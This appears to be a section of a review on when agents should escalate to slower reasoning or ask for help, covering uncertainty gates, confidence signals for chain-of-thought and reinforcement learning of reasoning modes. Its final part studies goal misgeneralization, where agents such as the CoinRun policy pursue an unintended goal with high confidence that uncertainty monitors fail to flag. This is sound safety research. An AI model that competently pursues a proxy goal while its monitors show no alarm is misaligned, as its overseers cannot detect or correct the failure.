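SOFAI's gate uses records of each solver's past performance. A policy in a new environment has no such record, so some designers use its uncertainty instead. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) introduced ASK (Adaptive Safety through Knowledge), which consults a language model when a policy trained by reinforcement learning is uncertain. They tested it in FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so the average reward is the success rate.

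To measure uncertainty, ASK runs the policy's network 100 times on the same observation, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. The 100 runs act as an inexpensive ensemble. If $p_i(a)$ is the probability of move $a$ in run $i$ and $\bar p(a)$ is the average over $N$ runs, the uncertainty is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_a p_i(a)\log\frac{p_i(a)}{\bar p(a)}}_{\text{disagreement between runs}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_a -p_i(a)\log p_i(a)}_{\text{indecision within runs}}.$$

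The first part estimates epistemic uncertainty. The two parts add up to the entropy score that Labiosa and Hanna use for discrete moves, so ASK also responds to ties between moves. If half the runs give "left" a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, with "right" as the only alternative, the parts are 0.37 and 0.33. If every run gives "left" a probability of 0.5, the parts are 0 and 0.69, and the total is 0.69 in both cases. Monteiro and colleagues include the second part because they expect a language model to be able to break ties.

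An automated search set the threshold, within a range of 0.10 to 1.20. For language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it settled on values above 0.9, which limited how often unreliable advice could interfere. On new 8 × 8 maps, the size used in training, the policy alone had a success rate of 79%. Adding a language model through ASK never raised this rate, and one model lowered it to 71%. The models that did not lower the success rate were often consulted but almost never changed the policy's move.

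ASK helped much more on smaller maps. A policy trained on 8 × 8 maps never reached the goal on 4 × 4 maps, but with a language model of 32 or 72 billion parameters it succeeded 95% of the time. On 7 × 7 maps, the success rates with these models were 58% and 68%. The gate opened at every step on all the smaller maps, which was reasonable because the policy alone almost always failed there. The experiment therefore mostly shows that a large enough language model can replace a failing policy, and it doesn't show that the gate can choose the right moments to open.

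Much the same research group later built PACT (Plan, Align, Commit, Think), which has the language model write a whole plan. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) used a small model of 2 billion parameters, which proposes one move at a time while a hand-written program simulates the result. A checker then tests whether the plan avoids the holes and reaches the goal, and sends it back if not. Once a plan passes, the agent follows it to the end, unless it slips off course and has to get back to the plan.

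PACT's signal is only the first part of the uncertainty formula, so a tie doesn't raise it. In the detailed description of the system, the planner starts at the beginning of the episode, and the agent switches to a verified plan whenever one is ready. The threshold only determines whether the agent stops and waits for the plan. Gavenski and colleagues measured an average uncertainty of about 0.09 on a separate set of maps and set the threshold at 0.1. They take 0.09 as normal for familiar conditions, but the policy had never trained on those maps either. They don't report how often the policy was wrong above and below the threshold, so we can't calculate its rates of misses and false alarms.

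| Success rate | 6 × 6 | 6 × 6, slippery | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Policy alone | 93% | 64% | 79% |
| Language model alone | 47% | 47% | 42% |
| ASK | 89% | 63% | 74% |
| SayCan | 88% | 53% | 62% |

SayCan, an older system, scores a language model's suggestions one step at a time. On the slippery maps, it used the language model about as often as PACT but succeeded far less often. Gavenski and colleagues attribute the difference largely to PACT's commitment to a plan. But PACT also checks its moves in a simulator, which SayCan and ASK don't do, and this could explain much of its advantage. PACT's planner also receives a list of the moves that lead into holes. An ordinary path-finding program could solve grids this small if it had the map and a simulator, but the comparison doesn't include one.

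### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A gate based on confidence works only if the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This is different from *calibration*, which means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct answers. Another model might also be right 60% of the time, but have 35% confidence in every right answer and 30% in every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 32% would separate all its mistakes from its correct answers.

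The usual measure of this separation is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) compared AUROC with calibration in the shooting game Doom. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so its results need repeating.

Bailo asked small, fast models 600 questions about which command to choose, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item or opening a door. He counted an answer as correct if it matched the choice of a rule-based program. He then passed the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence to a slower reasoning model, and compared the result with passing on a random 30%. The table shows four of the fast models. A lower calibration error is better.

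| Fast model | Accuracy alone | Calibration error | AUROC | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.16 | 0.89 | 15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.29 | 0.77 | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.28 | 0.61 | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.21 | 0.60 | −2 points |

The most accurate model gained nothing from the gate. Across nine models, each tested with the options in two different orders, the rank correlation between AUROC and gain was 0.87, though this figure is less certain because the 18 results aren't independent. Bailo used half of the games to choose the model and the share of answers to pass on, then measured the gain on the other half. The gain was 13 points with the options in their usual order and 8 points with the options shuffled. The combination didn't clearly beat the reasoning model alone in either case, but it used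 the reasoning model for only some of the answers.

The base version of Laya had the highest AUROC, but within one kind of situation its AUROC was 0.52, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence was higher for fights and doors, which it usually got right, than for leaving the level, which it got wrong. This difference was enough to make the gate useful here, but such a signal would miss an unusual mistake in a kind of situation the model normally handles well, such as taking a familiar turn onto a street that has become one-way.

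### Thinking while the game goes on

Bailo also tested the gate in live games, where the fast model made a decision every half second. The gate called a reasoning model when any of these signals appeared:

| Signal | Condition |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | Below the threshold for three decisions in a row |
| Stuck | Hardly any movement in 5 seconds, with no enemy in sight |
| Blocked | Three of the last six commands could not be carried out |
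| Loop | The same command in at least 80% of decisions over 15 seconds |
| No new ground | No new part of the map reached in 15 seconds |

As a control, one version had the same gate but no reasoning. Whenever the gate opened, the agent simply committed to exploring. Each version played three games of three minutes on the same map. The averages for the typed-decisions version of Laya were:

| Version | Map squares visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
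|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning without commitment to a plan | 61 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning with commitment | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Fixed rule: explore | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

No version reached the exit in any of the 33 games. Agents covered as much ground with the fixed rule as with reasoning, so the benefit seems to come mainly from interrupting the fast model and sticking to something else. The base version of Laya stood still for whole games on its own, but visited 66 squares with reasoning and 81 with the fixed rule. Agents died less often with reasoning in both comparisons, but this could be chance because each version played only three games.

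The reasoning often failed at doors. The game reported to the model that a door was closed but not whether it was locked, and Bailo's instructions mentioned that some doors need keys. In three versions with these instructions, all 25 failed plans ended at a closed door. The model inferred 17 times that it needed a key and chose to open the door only once. Without the instructions, it went back to collecting items. Like Robo-Soar with the prism, the agent had detected a problem but lacked the knowledge to fix it.

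### Robots that can also ask a person

More thinking doesn't help if only another person has the missing information. A robot told to "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side" can't work out whether the speaker is left-handed. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy therefore give the gate several possible responses in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026).

Their robot's policy proposes several sequences of movements. A world model predicts what each would do, and a model that handles both images and text describes the predicted outcomes in words. It then assigns a probability to each outcome as the best match for the request, and to "none of the above". The gate keeps every option above a threshold. In one of their examples, the policy's proposals would put the block in the back left hole, put it in the back right hole, or fail to insert it. With a threshold of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, their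 figures work out like this:

| Request | Back left | Back right | Fails to insert | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back left hole | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Act |
| Dominant-hand side | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Ask which side |
| Front left hole | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.87 | Ask a person to demonstrate |

The researchers set the threshold from labelled examples, using a method with a statistical guarantee. After a demonstration, the robot trains a small correction to its policy. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement on ambiguous requests over earlier systems that used the model's probabilities without this calibration. They also point out that proposed movements can differ when nothing is wrong, since there are many good ways to pick up a cup. Predicting the movements' outcomes reduces these false alarms, but the robot must do this before every stage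 of the task, so even easy decisions involve some deliberation.

### Before or after a failure

Some gates trigger the slow system only after something has gone wrong. Bailo cites SwiftSage, an agent from 2023 that switches to slower planning after invalid actions or a lack of reward. In FrozenLake these signals would come too late, because the first fall into a hole ends the game. ASK and PACT therefore use uncertainty to intervene before a failure, and SOFAI's planning version simulates each proposed plan, which can reveal errors even in plans proposed with high confidence.

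Bailo's live games included one gate that used only low confidence and another that used only the four signs of poor progress. Agents with the confidence gate visited 66 squares and opened 8.0 doors, while those with the progress gate visited 83 squares and opened 8.7 doors. The progress gate also called the reasoning model less often, four times per game instead of seven. Three games with each gate are too few to conclude that waiting for signs of poor progress is better.

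What the agent does while the slow system works also matters. SOFAI's grid doesn't change while the slow solver works, so the agent loses only time. PACT waits up to a set limit and then lets the policy act again. In Doom, the fast model kept playing while the reasoning model worked. In the versions with instructions and commitment, the typical plan took effect 9 to 29 seconds after the picture of the game it was based on. A car at 50 km/h covers about 125 metres in nine seconds, so a plan that late could be for a junction the driver has already passed. Other agents run the slow system continuously. AgileThinker, which Bailo also cites, lets its fast component read the slow one's unfinished reasoning.

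A moving robot may not be able to stop safely to deliberate. In 2024, Rohan Sinha and colleagues designed a two-stage monitor to address this. A fast detector compares the current scene with scenes from normal operation. If the scene is too unusual, the detector calls a language model, which decides whether the robot should carry on or switch to a fallback, such as landing a drone at a particular site. Meanwhile, the robot's controller chooses only movements that keep the fallbacks within reach. This protects the robot if the language model answers within the time the controller allows.

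## Language models that choose when to reason

ASK and PACT call on a language model when a faster policy is in doubt. Language models face a similar choice about their own answers. A model's default is to answer a question directly, but it can also deliberate by writing out intermediate steps first, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, measured both on seven sets of questions. Reasoning before every answer raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 68% to 84%. It also took about 880 more tokens per question. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

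Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both from 2025, let the user turn reasoning on or off or set its length. The user then has to guess how hard each question is, and much of the research since has tried to automate that guess.

### Inside the model, in a router or in a cascade

A designer can put the choice in one of three places:

- **Inside one model.** The model's first token selects a mode, and the model then either reasons or answers directly.
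- **In a router.** A separate program reads the question and picks a model before any model has answered. One example, RouteLLM, estimates how likely a strong model is to give a better answer than a weak one.
- **In a cascade.** A cheap model answers first, and the question goes to a costlier model if the answer looks weak.

A router chooses a model from the question alone. A cascade tries the weaker model first and can examine its answer before deciding whether to escalate, but every escalated question then requires two answers. Suppose the weaker model uses 1 unit of compute per question, the stronger one uses 10, and 40% of questions need the stronger one. A router that identifies those questions perfectly uses an average of 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 units per question, and an equally accurate cascade uses 1 + 4 = 5. The extra first answers add little to the total if the weaker model uses much less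 compute than the stronger one.

A single model can also serve as both stages of a cascade. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' design, the model first answers directly, then answers again with reasoning if its confidence in the first answer is below a threshold.

### Measuring doubt token by token

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a cascade can measure confidence without any extra training. A common measure is *perplexity*:

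$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the question and the tokens before it. Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token, and it rises with doubt.

Suppose the answer is a date in three tokens, with a probability of 0.3 for the day, 0.8 for the month and 0.9 for the year. The product is 0.216, which is 0.6 cubed, so the perplexity is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the threshold is 1.5, the perplexity exceeds it and the cascade escalates.

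Averaging across tokens can hide a doubtful one. If the model puts the same date in a sentence with nine other tokens, all of them certain, the perplexity falls to about 1.14 and the cascade accepts the answer, even though the day's probability has not changed. Another measure, the *margin*, is the difference in probability between the most likely option and the runner-up. If another day had a probability of 0.25, the margin for the day would be only 0.05.

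Token probabilities can also produce false alarms. A model that could write the same date as either "12 March" or "March 12" splits its probability between two first tokens, so it looks uncertain even if it would give the same date every time. Researchers can correct for this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing, but that takes more computation.

### How well confidence works

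Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared four signals: perplexity, margin, the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true, and the confidence it stated as a number. They set each threshold on a random tenth of the questions, choosing the one that used the least reasoning while keeping accuracy within a percentage point of that from always reasoning, and tested it on the rest. The table gives the signal that cut reasoning most for each model.

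| Model | Signal | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy with the threshold | Questions reasoned about | Tokens saved per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Margin | 79.9% | 79.1% | 68% | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | Probability of "true" | 83.8% | 82.8% | 74% | 171 |
| Qwen3-8B | Probability of "true" | 79.1% | 78.4% | 91% | 87 |

Using the signal to choose which questions to reason about works better than choosing at random. GPT-OSS-20B reached 79% accuracy while reasoning about 68% of the questions, and would have reached about 72% if the same share had been chosen at random. The model skipped reasoning on almost a third of the questions but saved only about 13% of the tokens that reasoning adds, presumably because it would have reasoned only briefly about the questions it skipped.

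No signal worked for every model. With margin or perplexity, the only acceptable threshold for the two Qwen3 models made them reason on every question. Stated confidence was almost useless for all three models, which still reasoned on about 99% or more of the questions.

The researchers chose thresholds that would keep accuracy high. At those thresholds, GPT-OSS-20B reasoned needlessly on 26.5% of all questions and skipped reasoning that would have corrected its answer on 1.3%. Qwen3-8B reasoned needlessly on 51%. Given how the thresholds were chosen, the low rate of missed corrections isn't evidence that the signal accurately identifies when reasoning is needed.

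A low chance of being right is also not enough reason to escalate because, as with planning, escalation is worthwhile only where the slower answer is likely to be better. For comparison, Lewis-Lim and colleagues include an ideal trigger, which calls for reasoning exactly when the direct answer is wrong. With this trigger, GPT-OSS-20B would reason on about 46% of the questions but would still get 15% of all questions wrong after reasoning. About a third of its reasoning would therefore not lead to a correct answer.

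### Training a model to choose, and how it collapses

A model can instead learn the choice by reinforcement learning. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, write the usual reward as

$$U=R_{\text{acc}}+\gamma R_{\text{len}},$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{len}}$ is higher for shorter output, and $\gamma$ sets how much brevity counts. A bonus for brevity amounts to a charge for thinking.

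Training of this kind often collapses, leaving a model that always reasons or never does. This happens partly because of GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, plus 0.5 if the model gives it without reasoning. The model answers a question correctly four times, three times directly and once after reasoning. The average reward is 1.375, but the reasoned answer gets only 1, so training makes reasoning less likely even though it led to the right answer.

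Length makes this worse, because the algorithm divides each response's influence by its number of tokens. The token that selects the mode then counts 50 times as much in a direct answer of 200 tokens as in a reasoned one of 10,000.

Xu and colleagues changed both steps. They compared answers on correctness alone, then added a small bonus for correct direct answers, so a correct reasoned answer never counted against reasoning. They also reduced the effect of length and gave the mode token ten times its normal weight. At the normal weight, the balance between the modes hardly changed.

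Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-Reasoner*, trained models that handle images and text to choose between reasoning and answering directly. For each training question, they ran the model several times in each mode and compared the success rates. They rewarded the choice to reason if reasoning clearly helped, and the choice to answer directly if direct answers were reliable and reasoning did worse. In unclear cases they rewarded neither. This is close to measuring the value of computation for each question, though it only works for questions with known answers. They also penalised a mode when the model overused it and did worse with it.

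In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) first applied GRPO to questions about document images, but their model soon stopped reasoning altogether. To prevent this, they use the entropy of the mode token, which selects between reasoning and answering directly. The entropy is 1 when the two modes are equally likely and about 0.47 when one has a probability of 0.9. They reward high entropy early in training, so that the model tries both modes, and low entropy later, so that it settles. When they rewarded low entropy from the start, the model never reasoned, and its accuracy on the harder of two tests was 18.7%, compared with 26.5% for the full method.

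The table compares each trained model with versions that always or never reason. Xu and colleagues' first two results are for a 7-billion-parameter model, and Switch-Reasoner's results are for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method and test | Always reasons | Never reasons | Chooses | Answered without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, MATH-500 (competition maths) | 90.6% | 75.1% | 92.4% | 78% |
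| Xu and colleagues, AIME 2025 (harder maths) | 59.3% | 20.2% | 64.6% | 10% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.5% | 35.3% | 50.4% | 31% |
| Switch-Reasoner, average score over 11 tasks | 71.9 | 65.8 | 72.2 | 62% |
| AdaThinking-E, ChartQA (reading charts) | 88.5% | 88.4% | 89.1% | 76% |
| AdaThinking-E, OCR-Reasoning (text in images) | 26.1% | 21.7% | 26.5% | 38% |

All three methods reduce reasoning without lowering these totals, and Xu and colleagues' model reasons more on harder tests. The training data was mathematical, so the GPQA results suggest that the choice of when to reason carries over to a new subject. They don't show that a model would choose correctly on a problem designed to look easier than it is.

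The gains over always reasoning are weaker evidence that the models choose well when to reason. On AIME 2025, Xu and colleagues' model reasoned on about 90% of the problems, so most of its 5-point gain probably came from better reasoning. AdaptThink, an earlier method that they trained from the same starting model, is a fairer comparison. It also answered about 10% of the problems without reasoning, and it scored 59.1%. RouteLLM answered 27% without reasoning and scored 51.7%.

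An average score can also hide weaker performance on one type of task. Switch-Reasoner scored slightly higher overall than always reasoning did, but on mathematics it scored 68.8, compared with 73.6 for always reasoning. Higher scores on general questions about images made up for that loss.

### Direct answers that still contain reasoning

Even the share of answers given "without reasoning" is inexact, because it counts answers in which the section reserved for reasoning is empty, and a model can still reason in the answer itself. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check the output of three Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. It detected reasoning in 92–100% of the answers, depending on the model and the test. On one set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,060 tokens per answer, occasionally writing "wait" as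 it corrected itself, and solved 24% of the problems. An older Qwen model without a reasoning mode wrote 1,730 tokens per answer and solved 7%.

The results from Xu and colleagues need the same caution. On AIME 2025, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged nearly 10,000 tokens per answer even when it never used the reasoning mode. Its default mode therefore already does some deliberation, much as the Sokoban network planned without a separate planner. Failing to trigger the reasoning mode may do less harm than the designers fear, but it also saves fewer tokens.

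### A familiar problem with an altered rule

A model's choice of reasoning mode can depend on factors unrelated to the question. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) examined small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate larger ones. The training examples mixed straightforward reasoning with reasoning that checks and revises itself, but did not indicate why a given question called for either style. The small models' choice depended largely on the first word of their own reasoning. They tended to check their work at length when the researchers set that word to "Okay", and their reasoning was usually short and direct when it was set to "To".

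Without intervention, the models often chose badly when to deliberate. They deliberated on questions about capital cities, where short answers were more accurate, and checked too little on *counterfactual arithmetic*, which is ordinary arithmetic with a changed rule. Starting their responses with "Okay" improved their results on the arithmetic by as much as 60%.

One example problem was to add 66 and 50 in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. The right-hand column gives 6. The next gives 6 + 5 = 11, which is one seven and four left over, so the answer is 146. The model worked out the four and the carried one correctly but then answered 116, the ordinary decimal sum. When it had to begin with "Okay", it did the sum in two ways, compared the results and answered 146.

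The wrong answer looks much like a capture error, with the decimal routine taking over at the last step. The model had identified the unusual base, so it did not simply misread the question, but it had no signal that the familiar ending was wrong.

A model may fail to detect in advance that a question needs careful thought, because it has to go by the question's surface or its own quick answer, and both can look ordinary. Nearly every sum like 66 + 50 in its training will have been decimal, so "116" could have high token probabilities and low perplexity. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure the models' confidence on these sums, so this part of the explanation is a guess, though it would match Reder and Ritter's finding that familiar numbers led people to choose recall.

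In a simpler experiment that does measure confidence, Nguyen and colleagues trained small models to follow a chain of equations that forks at the first step. After long training, the models were highly confident in the branch they took, even when it was wrong. Reordering the equations could change which branch they took. When the training examples began with a sentence explaining which branch led to the answer, the models kept finding correct solutions as training went on. The explanation gave them something to learn from besides the order of the equations.

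### Signals before and during reasoning

Once a model has begun to reason, it has more evidence for deciding whether to continue. *Early exit* methods use this evidence by letting the model reason in stages and checking after each stage whether it has reasoned enough. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, point out that choosing a mode means making the same decision before the first stage, with a stock phrase such as "I have finished thinking" in place of real reasoning. They tested whether early-exit methods still work at that point.

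FlashThink uses a language model to judge whether the reasoning so far is sufficient. When given only the stock phrase, the model always triggered more reasoning. The table shows how four other methods performed with a distilled model of 7 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Reasoning skipped | GPQA accuracy | Reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
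| Always reason | 92.3% | 0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Never reason | 87.6% | 100% | 19.2% | 100% |
| Confidence stated in words | 89.5% | 73% | 29.3% | 55% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 92.1% | 30% | 31.3% | 53% |
| Token probabilities | 92.6% | 18% | 47.0% | 4% |
| Entropy of the answer | 92.2% | 18% | 48.0% | 27% |

On GPQA, stated confidence did worse than skipping reasoning on a random 55% of the questions, which would have scored about 32%. Entropy did much better, scoring 48% where random skipping would have scored about 40%. But Tan and colleagues picked the thresholds for entropy and token probabilities by hand to get the best results on the test itself. A user can't do that with new questions, and the best threshold varied unpredictably between tasks and models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, even the best method did worse than random skipping at some thresholds.

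Some of the apparent gains also come from very small samples. Accuracy on AIME 2025 moved in steps of 6.7 points, which suggests that the test set had 15 problems. A reported gain of 6.7 points would then mean one more problem solved.

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing a mode is harder than stopping early, because the monitor has no reasoning about the particular question to use. This is plausible, but they didn't run the same monitors later in the reasoning. They rely on earlier studies for their evidence about stopping early. One found that a small network could detect from a model's internal activity whether its intermediate answers were correct, and another that successive reasoning steps reduce uncertainty and raise confidence in the correct answer.

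The base 7 sum shows that partial reasoning can reveal mistakes that are not apparent from a familiar-looking problem alone. Halfway through, the model had written down a 4, but its final answer, 116, has no 4 in it. A monitor that compared the answer with the steps could have caught the mistake. A method called Dynasor-CoT uses a simpler check. It asks the model for its current answer at regular intervals and stops the reasoning once the answer stays the same. If the model answered 116 at the first check and 146 at the second, the change would be a reason to continue.

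To get such a signal, the model has to start reasoning on every question. The extra computation can be small. If full reasoning takes 4,000 tokens, an initial 200 tokens adds 5%. The model then always deliberates briefly, without needing a trigger, and only has to decide whether to continue.

Further reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. When one of the small models in Nguyen and colleagues' study had to begin its reasoning about the capital of Greece with "Okay", it reached the correct answer, Athens, early on. It then reconsidered, returned to Thessaloniki several times, and gave that as its answer. A monitor that waits for the answer to stop changing would probably have accepted Thessaloniki too.

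## Why a capable policy with the wrong goal may raise no alarm

When Robo-Soar's gripper closed on nothing, the empty gripper was a clear signal that the robot had failed at what it was trying to do. An agent can also go wrong by competently pursuing a goal nobody wanted. On the first morning after her employer moves across town, the driver may drive to the old office without making any mistakes along the route.

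In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of failure in new situations. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting sensibly, for example by getting stuck. In *goal misgeneralization*, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They argue that goal misgeneralization can be more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one can steer towards very bad outcomes.

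### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

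An agent that runs right also collects some coins by accident, so its score can make it seem to be pursuing the coin when it isn't. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 new levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59% of them, but a program that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. They think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

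Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. For each path through a small grid, they calculated how likely an agent heading towards some goal would be to take it, and how likely a policy with no goal would be. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 99.99% when it led efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% when the policy got lost after its starting point changed.

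Capable behaviour in new situations seems to be common, at least in simple mazes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then gave them mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a score, and the difference between two objects' scores determined the probability of choosing each one. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. If the unfamiliar pairs had merely confused the agents, no set of scores could have predicted their choices this well.

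Predicting which goal an agent will pursue is hard. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### How a whole ensemble can agree on the wrong move

A policy's uncertainty about its actions reflects how well it has learned which move to make. The CoinRun agent has had a lot of practice going right, so its uncertainty will probably stay low when the coin is somewhere else.

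A made-up case shows how this can happen. An agent has to go left or right, and in training the end wall and the coin are always on the same side. The wall fills more of the picture, so let its feature $x_1$ be 3 when it is on the right and −3 when it is on the left. For the smaller coin, $x_2$ is 1 or −1. The policy computes a score

$$z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

and goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. If both weights start at zero, $w_1$ is therefore always three times $w_2$. The wall's feature is also three times as large, so the wall contributes nine times as much to the score as the coin.

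Suppose training stops when the score is 5 with the wall and the coin both on the right. The wall contributes 4.5 and the coin 0.5, and the agent has a 99.3% chance of going right. If the coin moves to the left, the score falls to 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, and the agent still has a 98.2% chance of going right. The entropy rises from 0.04 to 0.09, far below the 0.69 it would reach if left and right were equally likely.

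An ensemble doesn't help if all its members learn this way. Four networks whose weights start at zero end up identical, so their disagreement is exactly zero both in training and when the coin moves. Slightly different starting weights would make them differ slightly, but all four would still choose the wall.

The example also shows when disagreement within an ensemble would raise an alarm. Let $u_i$ be the wall's contribution in network $i$ and $v_i$ the coin's. The wall and the coin always indicate the same move during training, so training determines only the sum of their contributions. When they indicate opposite moves, the score is $u_i-v_i$, so the networks choose different moves only if $u_i$ is larger in some of them and $v_i$ is larger in others. Suppose one network had learned contributions of 1 and 4. Its score would be −3, and it would go right with probability 4.7%. For the ensemble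 to disagree, at least one member has to rely mainly on the harder feature, which nothing in the training data requires.

Real ensembles often lack such a member. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest feature in its test datasets. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained classifiers on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land, then tested them on other combinations. An ordinary ensemble of two networks was right only 34.8% of the time on the worst combination. Using a few labelled examples to pick the better network raised this only to 36%, so neither seems to have learned to classify by the bird itself.

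### Confidence far from the training data

Moving a coin changes only a small part of the picture, but policies can also be confident about inputs that are very different from anything in training. Suppose a camera fault in the example above makes both features ten times as large, with the wall on the right and the coin on the left. The score is 45 − 5 = 40, so the policy is more confident in the wrong move than it ever was in training.

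The same can happen in much larger networks. Many are built from units that output either zero or a linear function of their input, so the whole network divides its possible inputs into regions and is linear within each one. An input that moves in a straight line away from the training data eventually stays within one region. From there, the gap between the highest score and the next usually keeps growing, and confidence approaches 100%. More training data doesn't remove this effect, since there is always an outermost region. The argument doesn't apply directly to networks that rescale their internal activity to a fixed size, as many recent ones do, because their scores can't grow without limit. Their confidence can still be high enough to pass any reasonable threshold.

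Direct measurements of this in agents are less clear. In *RSCA*, Li reports an agent on simple control tasks whose entropy fell to about 0.01 while its reward collapsed to about 9, compared with more than 250 for another algorithm. Li says this agent converged too early, so it may have learned badly. That makes it a better example of confident incompetence than of the effect of a new situation.

Li proposes a different signal, disagreement within an ensemble of world models. This could detect a change in gravity, one of the changes Li tested. In CoinRun, however, the models' predictions would differ little, because running and jumping work the same way wherever the coin is.

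### Asking for help at the far wall

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent would ask for help at the right moments in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with random coin placement. Whenever its trigger for asking for help fired, the expert chose the action for that step. The expert had learned to pursue the right goal, so the results depended mainly on when the weak agent asked.

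The first five signals came from the weak agent's own choice of action:

- the probability of its most likely action
- the highest *logit*, the raw score that the network converts into a probability
- the probability of the action it actually picked
- the logit of that action
- the entropy of all the action probabilities

The agent asked for help when one of the first four signals was too low or the entropy was too high. To set the thresholds, Trinh and colleagues recorded each signal at every step of the training levels and took percentiles. For example, with the threshold at the 20th percentile of the first signal, the agent asked whenever its top probability was lower than on 80% of training steps.

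On the new levels, this threshold made the agent ask on about 20% of steps, and the other percentiles also matched. If the misplaced coins had made the policy less certain overall, the agent would have asked on more than 20% of steps. The weak agent therefore seems to have been about as confident with the coin in the wrong place as in the usual one.

With each of the five signals, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it asked for help very rarely, and no signal was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent detects at the wall that the level isn't ending as it should. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the agent reached the coin at the wall, so the policy was never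 trained on what to do next.

They then looked for unusual observations instead of uncertain actions. They used *Deep-SVDD*, a method that trains a network to place all normal observations close to a central point. The anomaly score of an observation is its distance from that point:

$$s(x)=\lVert f(x)-c\rVert,$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output for observation $x$ and $c$ is the centre. In one version, $x$ was the raw image. In the other it was the activity of the weak agent's second-to-last layer, which is the agent's internal description of the scene. The raw images worked only slightly better than the action signals, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. The internal features worked clearly better.

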